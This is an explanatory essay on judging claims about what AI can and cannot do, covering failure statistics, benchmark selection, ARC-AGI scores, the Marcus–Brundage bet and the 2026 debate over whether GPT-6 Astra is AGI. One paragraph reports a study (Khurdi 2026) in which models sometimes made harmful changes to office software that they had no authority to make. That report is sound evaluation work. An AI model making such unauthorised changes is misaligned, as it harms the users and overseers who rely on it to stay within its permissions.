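The formulas treat tries as independent, but tries with the same prompt often aren't. Suppose a tester writes ten prompts and runs each one 30 times, and the system fails all 300 times. If success depends entirely on the prompt, the 300 failures count as only ten observations. Up to 26% of such prompts could still work, rather than the 1% limit that 300 independent failures would give.

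In less extreme cases, statisticians divide the number of tries by a *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tries in each group of similar prompts, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are, usually from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a ρ of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. A run of 520 failures then counts as about 153, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 2%, which Kaur regards as a rough approximation. Kaur also points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the previous reply, has made one try, not 100.

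More tries don't help show that a system cannot do a task when something other than inability causes nearly all the failures. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions in stories, gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 600 questions. A content filter blocked 585 of them. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00, although several were among the hardest in the set. A tester who counted blocked questions as failures would have reported a score of about 2%.

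Poor elicitation can have the same effect, because a bad prompt can make a capable system fail a thousand times in a row. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, which means trying the same method on a system known to have the ability. If the method brings out the ability in only 60% of attempts on that system, a single failure on a new system is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. A new system that was just as capable and just as easy to prompt would still fail three independent attempts about 6% of the time. The template that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses for arguing that a system lacks an ability also calls for evidence that the testers tried hard enough to bring it out.

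Attempts at one task also reveal little about other tasks. If a system fails 299 times on one train journey, the limit of 1% applies only to that journey. To make a claim about journeys in general, the tester has to pick many at random, and the result applies only to the kinds of journey included in the draw. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, show that random sampling supports claims about average performance without any assumptions about how the system works. They also prove that tests on a sample can't in general establish that a system follows a rule in every case, because all its errors may be in untested cases. A system that adds wrongly for one pair of numbers in a million would pass 10,000 random tests 99% of the time. Similarly, failures on a random sample can show that a system rarely succeeds, but not that it fails on every task of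 that kind.

Finally, a limit on the chance of success in a single try may not carry over to a whole project. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four steps in a task called "Implement paper". They asked how many attempts at individual steps a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The answer was 185 if every failure sent the model back to the beginning, but only ten if the model kept the steps it had completed, because it would no longer have to get all four right in a row. Both figures assume that the steps are no easier in real use than in the test.

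### Choosing questions by failure

Some testers build a benchmark from questions that a system got wrong. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. On one try it will get about 100 wrong. A benchmark made of those 100 questions would seem to show what the system can't do, since its recorded score on them is zero. But the system would get about 90 of them right on a second try, because they were no harder for it than the others.

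Real systems vary from one run to the next. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models 20 office-software tasks, running each task between 8 and 32 times, and looked for harmful changes the models had no authority to make. No model made such a change on every run of any task. The most capable model did so in 5 of 32 runs of one task, so a tester who ran that task once would have an 84% chance of missing the problem. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take about 18 runs.

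Repeated tries separate bad luck from real difficulty. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of answering each of 950 questions correctly and no chance on another 50. On one try, it will fail about 145 questions, and about two thirds of those are questions it can usually answer. If the tester keeps only the questions the system gets wrong on all three of three tries, about 51 remain, and nearly all of them are ones it can't do. The tester should then measure the system's score on new tries, since the tries used to choose the questions were failures by definition.

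Repeating a test doesn't correct for faulty questions, because a system will keep "failing" a question whose answer key is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on several popular benchmarks, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rate reported for frontier models. If 20 questions in 1,000 are faulty and a system fails all of them plus 1% of the others, about two thirds of its failures come from faulty questions. *SABRE* (2026) builds image benchmarks only from questions that one model gets wrong, so it requires people to check each question for faults. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for training questions that compares two models over repeated tries. The filter kept a question if the stronger model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the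 weaker one's, or if the weaker model never succeeded. Its developers say that when the weaker model does better, the answer key often contains a plausible mistake.

Questions that defeat one system may be easier for another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a test of whether models could answer multiple-choice law questions from the options alone. The researchers removed the questions that one model could guess. That model then scored 20% on the rest, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, but GPT-5.6 scored 52% on the same questions.

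*ZeroBench* is a set of 100 questions about images, chosen because the leading models of the time could not answer them. All 20 systems tested at its release got every question wrong on the first try. Because the questions were chosen this way, those scores are weak evidence of how often the systems fail on questions about images in general. Scores from later systems are more informative. Among 26 newer systems tested over the following year, the best score was 19% when one right answer in five tries was enough, and 6% when all five had to be right.

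## From one system's failure to "AI cannot do this"

If a model fails all 299 careful tries at a task, the tester can conclude that this model succeeds less than 1% of the time. A journalist may well report that "AI" cannot do the task. That claim also covers stronger models, other settings and systems nobody has built yet, none of which the tester tried.

### How old the tested models are

In *Frontier Lag*, posted in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often academics generalise in this way. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for work from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned LLMs or well-known chatbots, and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested named models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming.

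For each paper they calculated a gap:

gap = E(best model available when the tests ran) − E(strongest model in the paper)

The median gap in E, a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. That is 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

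The size of the gap depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read stated when the tests took place, so they assumed a date 180 days before publication for the others. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. When they instead compared each paper with the best model on the day of publication, the median was 14.84 points, or about 14 months of progress at the pace they estimate. The 14.84-point figure needs almost no guessing, and it matters most to someone who reads a new paper to learn what AI can do now.

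They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or LLMs in general, give or take about five points. DeepSeek labelled only about 42% that way, but the estimate is higher because DeepSeek missed about a quarter of the general claims in a sample that people also read. The 52.5% includes favourable conclusions as well as claims of inability. Papers with negative conclusions did not test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, so the audit doesn't suggest that sceptics in particular rely on old models.

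Many papers also don't report the settings they used. Of 524 papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21% stated whether it was on. Several small handicaps can combine into a large one. If nine settings each reduce a system's performance by a tenth, and the effects multiply, only 39% of the original performance remains.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments with newer models, and they write that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A paper that tested GPT-4o mini without tools and concluded that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may be right about better models, but it gives no reason to think so.

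### Scores on tests built to be hard for AI

Old results are a particular problem when scores rise quickly. The table shows the best-known scores on three tests designed to be hard for AI. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver must infer from a few examples.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) |
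| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.50% (at release, March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

All three later scores belong to GPT-6 Astra. The ARC-AGI-2 figure comes from OpenAI's table, and the FrontierMath figure from Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece. The two FrontierMath scores are for different sets of problems, because Epoch corrected the benchmark between them. Errors in the original could explain only a little of the rise. Epoch says 42% of the problems in the whole benchmark had errors. If that share of the old problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have been about 9% on the rest.

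ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A system from the company Poetiq, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and refined its answers over repeated attempts, scored 54%. A researcher who tested a model in May 2025 and published seven months later could therefore have reported 3% as the state of AI when another system was already solving more than half the puzzles.

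Faisal (2026) gives later results in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report published by a small technology news site. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. In the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition, where entrants' programs run offline on hidden puzzles, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

These scores show that AI can solve these kinds of problem, but they are weaker evidence about the abilities the tests were meant to measure. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder described the first two ARC benchmarks as effectively saturated, yet every frontier model scored below 1% on the third. Skill at the old puzzles evidently did not carry over to the new games, at least under the conditions of the test.

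One reason may be that developers prepare for a test once it becomes famous. The Decoder reports that laboratories were tuning their systems to ARC's logic, and that Poetiq found many models did much worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, concludes that frontier models' reasoning still depended on how much relevant knowledge their training had covered. Some puzzles also need less general ability than the name ARC-AGI suggests. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after training from scratch.

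A low score can mislead in the same way. ARC-AGI-3's creators took the scores below 1% as a sign that AI was far from human-like adaptability, according to The Decoder. Yet OpenAI showed, by changing two settings, that some of the shortfall came from the harness. By the end of July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed three systems with scores of 99% or 100% on the public demonstration games. Their developers had added software that, for example, wrote a working model of each game as a program and planned moves with it. These results show that some systems containing a language model can score far above 1%, but because the games were public, the results don't show how the systems would do on hidden ones.

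In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring ability more directly. They rate each question by how much it demands of particular abilities and kinds of knowledge, and separately by features such as its length and how easy the answer is to guess. A tester can then estimate how difficult a question a model can handle and predict how it will do on questions outside the benchmark. They would replace "can LLMs reason?" with "how much do LLMs reason?", whose answer can change from one model to the next without reversing an earlier verdict.

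### Proofs about one kind of system

Some negative results do apply to systems nobody has tested. A proof about a type of system covers every system of that type, however its developers trained it. The halting problem proof covers all programs, but other proofs concern the *transformer*, the network design behind most LLMs. A transformer produces each token in one *pass* of its input through a fixed number of layers.

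Suppose five cups stand in a row, and you have to work out where the leftmost cup ends up after a long list of instructions such as "swap the first and third". In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, in one pass, a transformer that stores its numbers with limited precision can compute only what a certain class of very shallow circuits can. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot solve the cup problem for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can solve it in one pass for every length, however much data it is trained on.

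A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. A network with dozens of layers might therefore manage any list that a person would type. The theorem would still be true, because it only rules out a network that can manage lists of every length.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap, which a single pass can handle. A list of 1,000 swaps then takes 1,000 short lines. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in a later paper that transformers that can write enough intermediate steps can solve every problem that is tractable for an ordinary computer. The model can also use a tool, writing and running a short program that applies the swaps to a list of any length.

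People have a similar limit, since few could follow 1,000 swaps in their heads but many could do it on paper. The proof supports the claim that no transformer of this kind can track swaps for every length in one pass. It doesn't support the claim that LLMs cannot track them, because chatbots take a new pass for every token they write. Removing the limit doesn't guarantee success either. The later theorem shows only that suitable networks exist, so training may not find one, and a model can make a mistake on any line it writes.

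### What a checkable claim contains

A claim about AI in general needs a stated link between the system someone tested and the others it covers. A proof can provide that link. Without one, the claim is a forecast, and readers can check a forecast only if its author states a few details:

- *System.* The exact version of the model.
- *Date.* When the tests took place, not when the paper came out.
- *Settings.* The harness, tools, prompt, reasoning mode and spending limit.
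- *Tries.* The number of attempts and successes, and how the tester chose the tasks.
- *Class.* Which other systems the claim covers, until when, and why they should fail too.
- *Withdrawal.* The result that would make the author give up the claim.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a paper would need only about two sentences to state the exact model, the level of AI its claim is about, and whether reasoning was on.

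Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* gives a good example of a pass mark for a task with unclear cases. In chess, a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it. Khoja's forecast is about an AI referee for this rule, which should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable grounds for its decision in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. By treating the two kinds of case separately, Khoja avoids demanding perfect agreement where human referees disagree.

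### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet over AGI with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

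A panel of judges will decide after the deadline, so no task has an official result yet. The table summarises how clear each task is and the evidence available by December 2026.

| Task | How clear it is | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, explain its plot and know when to laugh | Plot questions are easy to mark, laughter is not | No direct test known |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it implies | Fairly clear, but without a pass mark | Metaculus forecasters in early 2025 gave 99% by 2030 |
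| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious inventions | Facts are checkable, quality needs judges | No direct test known |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Clear once someone picks the games | Strong results on ARC-AGI-3, but its games are small and turn-based |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Inventions are checkable, but the number of briefs is missing | Progress on a related test |
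| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Strict, and hard to verify | No direct test known |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Depends on judges' taste | No direct test known |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Depends on judges' taste | No direct test known |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | May take years to judge | OpenAI has reported a proof about equations of fluid flow, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize |
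| Convert published proofs into a form software can check | Very clear: 20 papers out of 20 | Metaculus forecasters in early 2025 gave 90% by 2030 |

The legal test comes closest to the terms of the bet. A submission scores zero if it contains a material factual error such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. Both rates could still be low, so the comparison doesn't show how close Astra is to writing briefs that a lawyer could file unchecked.

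"Bug-free" may be too strict a condition for the programming task. If a programmer makes one mistake per 1,000 lines on average, and the mistakes fall at random, only about one in 22,000 programs of 10,000 lines will have none. The task also allows the instructions to come from a non-expert, which may be the harder part. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi judged, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

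Ernest Davis framed the proof task, but it became clear only after he discussed it with Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about it. The resulting standard is demanding, since a system that converts 95% of such papers correctly has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

In other respects the bet is well specified. Marcus and Brundage name a date, a rough budget of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, and the result that decides the bet. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it. The systems may be adapted to each task, but they can't be ten completely separate ones. For most tasks, the bet doesn't set a number of tries, so the judges must decide what counts as "reliably".

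The outcome will be weaker evidence of what AI cannot do than the bet's framing suggests. Three of the tasks demand prize-winning work, so a system that did the other seven would still lose Brundage the bet, despite doing nearly everything on the list that most people can and a good deal that they can't. The odds are also a poor guide to Brundage's confidence. His stake makes financial sense only if he is at least 91% confident of winning, but both men have promised to donate their stakes to charity whoever wins. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

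### Rewriting a loose claim

"AI cannot adapt to unfamiliar situations" is a typical loose claim, and many readers could have drawn it from the first ARC-AGI-3 scores. In spring 2026, ARC Prize analysed 160 recorded games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that both scored below 1% and made three recurring kinds of error. A critic could have used this evidence to write:

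In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's official harness, and 160 recorded games show three recurring kinds of error. Because the errors recur, LLM-based systems will probably stay below 50% on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games until the end of 2026, whatever harness or tools they use. A score of 50% or more verified by ARC Prize would refute this forecast.

A careful critic would add the reasoning setting and the number of games each model played, but readers can check each part separately even without them. The first sentence records two models' results and is still true. The forecast held in July, when the community systems reached 99% and 100%, because those scores were on public games. It failed in September, when Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden ones. The critic saw real recurring errors in two models under one test's conditions, but was wrong to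 extend them to every system built around an LLM.

Someone who had written only that AI cannot adapt could have replied in September that Astra's games were too simple to count.

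## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

A single working AGI would refute every argument that nobody can build one. People who announce AGI should therefore state the exact system, the test and the standard, as a careful sceptic has to. In 2026 such announcements ranged from an article in *Nature* to a three-word claim by the head of a chip company.

### The case that AGI is already here

In their *Nature* comment of February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his three co-authors apply to machines the standard that people apply to one another. People judge a colleague by what she can do, without inspecting her brain or expecting her to know every subject. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their definition of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several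 domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, which rules out a calculator, and depth means strong performance within those domains. Humans are the clear examples that show how much is "sufficient".

According to a University of California article by Erika Johnson, Chen and colleagues look for three increasingly demanding kinds of evidence:

- *Turing-test level*: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
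- *Expert level*: gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- *Superhuman level*: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They conclude that frontier LLMs already meet the first two, and they don't require the third of a machine because hardly any human meets it.

They use this standard to answer several common objections. Models make mistakes, but so do people, and nobody has to be perfect or superhuman to count as intelligent. Critics also say that a model trained on words is confined to words. Chen and colleagues reply that language is "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality", so a system can learn about the world from text. Others object that a model may have no inner experience, but people call one another intelligent without being able to observe each other's inner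 experience.

The comparison with people has a weakness, though, because machine abilities are less closely linked than human ones, as Deep Blue showed. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also read a bus timetable and notice that a shop has closed, so one impressive result is good evidence of their other abilities. The same exam result is weaker evidence about a model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted earlier in 2026 that there are "very basic tasks that a human can do that our AI still struggles with", as R&D World reports. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by relying on several domains, but testers still have to look for the gaps directly.

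*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the four authors argue for "general intelligence" and then slip into the term "AGI". A person can have general intelligence without being able to do everything that people do. A surgeon, for example, may be hopeless at translating poetry. The usual definition of AGI, however, covers the whole range of intellectual tasks, which no one person could manage. A reader could therefore accept that a chatbot is generally intelligent in Chen's sense and still deny that it is AGI in the usual one.

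### Two replies

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short response in *Nature*. Their longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues mistake good performance on tasks for intelligence and reach their conclusion by redefining AGI.

Their evidence includes a 2025 study of medical models that stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after small changes to the cases. They also point to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. These examples are good reasons to distrust particular scores, and researchers can check newer models for the same problems.

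Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that automation by AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much output an economy gets from its inputs, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That gain depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do, so even a very capable system could produce a small one.

They also argue that behaviour alone can't reveal intelligence, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed that pigeons could learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Few people would conclude from this that pigeons can reason abstractly. A more recent study asked people and LLMs to rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting,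 people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

Both examples give more reason to demand better tests than to look beyond behaviour. Researchers know from a pigeon's failures at other tasks that it lacks abstract reasoning. The models' overconfidence is also behaviour, and a test that scored confidence as well as the final rating would have detected it.

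Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition. That definition measures only the rewards an agent collects, regardless of how the agent works internally, so it supports their demand for breadth but not their demand for the right mechanism. Their objection to a lower standard is stronger, since matching one person is easier than covering the range of tasks that people can do collectively.

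Chen and colleagues rely on *functionalism*, the view that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Eryk Salvaggio also criticises this way of judging by behaviour. He argues that engineers built LLMs to produce convincing language, so convincing language can't then serve as independent evidence of thought. He calls it circular to use the same test to build a system and to evaluate it.

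The objection is strong for conversation. If a company trains a model on judges' ratings of how human it sounds, a high rating shows mainly that the training worked. The objection is much weaker where success doesn't depend on anyone's impression. A program either runs or fails, and proof-checking software tests only whether a proof is valid. Salvaggio accepts this for code and limits his worry to tasks where language has to convey something. A model can write comforting words to a lonely person without keeping them company, and it can't write about police violence from experience.

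### Facts and words

If two people would still disagree about whether a system is AGI after agreeing on every test result, they disagree about what "AGI" means. The argument over whether Pluto is a planet is similar. It continued after a space probe flew past Pluto in 2015 and measured it precisely, because people had never disagreed about its size.

| Disagreement | About | How to deal with it |
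|---|---|---|
| Do models stay accurate when a case changes slightly? | Facts | Alter the cases and test again, with people as a comparison |
| Do high exam scores predict good work over several months? | Facts | Follow the same system from the exam into the job |
| Must AGI match one person or the whole human range? | The word | Say which one is meant |
| Must a machine reach its answers as people do? | The word | Say whether the definition includes it |
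| Is comforting a lonely person an intellectual task? | The word, and what people value | Put it on the list of tasks or leave it off |

Chen and Quattrociocchi disagree about both how reliable models are and what counts as intelligence. A much more reliable model would answer the complaint that small changes to a problem can make models fail, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still deny that it was intelligent, on the grounds that it worked by statistical approximation.

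### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* recounts that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

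Earlier in the year, Brockman had described himself as "70 to 80% there". Without a scale for that percentage, nobody can tell what Astra added to make up the remaining 20 or 30 points.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang also wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that the stock market reacted little.

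Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* His definition then was a modest one, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. In September, neither he nor Brockman gave a definition or a test. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

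Both men benefit commercially if people believe them. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Others at OpenAI were more guarded. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

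Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two critics who object for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This factual claim is easy to test, and one such task, fairly tested, would refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI because AGI has no definition stable enough to judge by. If she is right about the definition, though, nobody can conclude that Astra falls short either.

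People who define AGI differently can go on disagreeing about whether it has arrived however capable the machine becomes, just as people still disagree about whether Pluto is a planet. The continuing dispute therefore doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived, although Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues that it does because a real arrival would end the argument.

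In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, analysts at the consulting firm Forrester classify Astra as "competent AGI" because it can learn, collaborate and build its own tools. They apply a definition they had published thirteen months earlier, so they at least did not choose their standard in hindsight. They concede that Astra learns only within a session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. An employee with those limitations might still be useful, but few managers would consider him as capable as his colleagues.

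When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark behind much of the excitement, it said a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It does expect any future AGI to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra's 62.7% there falls short of that. Astra's 99.9% in the other harness would not have been enough anyway.

In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported researchers' warnings that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. That may be true of other benchmarks, but Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 came from a change of harness.

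### Checking Astra against the proposed tests

On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It began by acknowledging that no test of AGI is generally accepted. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the assessment distinguishes direct results for Astra, results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the Society found no comparable test.

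| Proposed test | What the machine must do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Direct results: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Turing's imitation game | Converse like a person | Results for earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Produce something its designers can't account for through its design | Results for earlier GPT models only |
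| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Do at least eight of ten demanding tasks | At Astra's launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them |
| Coffee Test | Go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee | No robot test among the evaluations that the Society describes |

Direct results are the best kind of evidence, but many have no pass mark. AGI Society lists Astra's scores, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Whether 57.2% is good depends on the comparison. No single person knows enough Latin, chemistry and topology to score that high unaided, though Astra had tools. A panel with an expert in every field might do much better. The score counts in Astra's favour by Chen's standard, but it falls short if the standard is the whole range of human ability.

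Results for earlier models may not carry over to newer ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which judges talked for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, then picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Astra is more capable at most things, but it might not do as well on this test. Its developers may have trained it to say openly that it is an AI, and a model that does so would fail every time without being any less intelligent.

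Results can also come from a stronger system than the one claimed to be AGI. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with everything that OpenAI's systems can do. AGI has to be one system. If five systems each passed a different two of ten tests, AI would have passed all ten, but no single system would have passed more than two.

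The Society names evaluations of Astra in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None of these puts it in control of a robot, so they don't show whether it could pass the Coffee Test. Anyone who claims that Astra would pass or fail has to test it. A definition of AGI that covers only intellectual work doesn't require the Coffee Test.

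According to Diario TI, the Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI. New results could change that conclusion even if Astra did not change.

### One set of evidence, three verdicts

Three definitions give three different answers about Astra, even though the evidence stays the same.

| Definition | Evidence that matters most | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
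| Chen and colleagues: enough breadth and depth by human standards | Strong results in mathematics, programming, science and unfamiliar games | AGI |
| OpenAI's charter: "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No comparison with workers across the economy; a need for close supervision | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in all ten areas of cognition | Learning that lasts only for a session | Not AGI |

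Astra easily meets the first definition, because Chen and colleagues thought that weaker models already did. It can't keep what it learns, but that doesn't disqualify it, because people with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories either and are still generally intelligent.

Testing the claim against the second definition would require comparing Astra with workers in a representative range of jobs, weighted by value. OpenAI's benchmark scores don't make that comparison. The definition also requires the system to be autonomous. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind with the rent and approved leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The shop opened months before Astra's release, so the losses mostly reflect earlier models, but they show why good results on separate tasks don't establish that an AI can run a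 business.

Under the third definition, Astra's strength in mathematics can't make up for forgetting what it learned in earlier sessions. If OpenAI gave a later model lasting memory, the verdict might change under this definition but would stay the same under Chen's.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, the term "AGI" had legal force. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights originally covered only technology from before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from announcing AGI, since it would keep its most valuable systems, and Microsoft stood to lose. The companies later agreed to use a profit threshold, reportedly $100 billion, instead of a judgement.

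Willison traces how the clause changed. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) set out what depended on the result:

- *Exclusive rights.* Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud service remained the only one to offer OpenAI's programming interface, until AGI.
- *Models and products.* Microsoft's rights to use these ran through 2032 and now included systems developed after AGI.
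- *Research methods.* Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

The panel removed the most obvious conflict of interest, because OpenAI could no longer trigger the change alone. AGI also mattered less to Microsoft, because its rights to models and products would continue either way. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

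Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again. In its 27 April announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the new terms would simplify the partnership and make it more predictable. Foley (2026) explains in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI can now offer all its services through any cloud company, though Microsoft remains its main cloud partner. According to Huxiu, the companies also replaced the AGI trigger with fixed periods. Fixed periods are much easier to plan around than an event that experts can't agree how to recognise.

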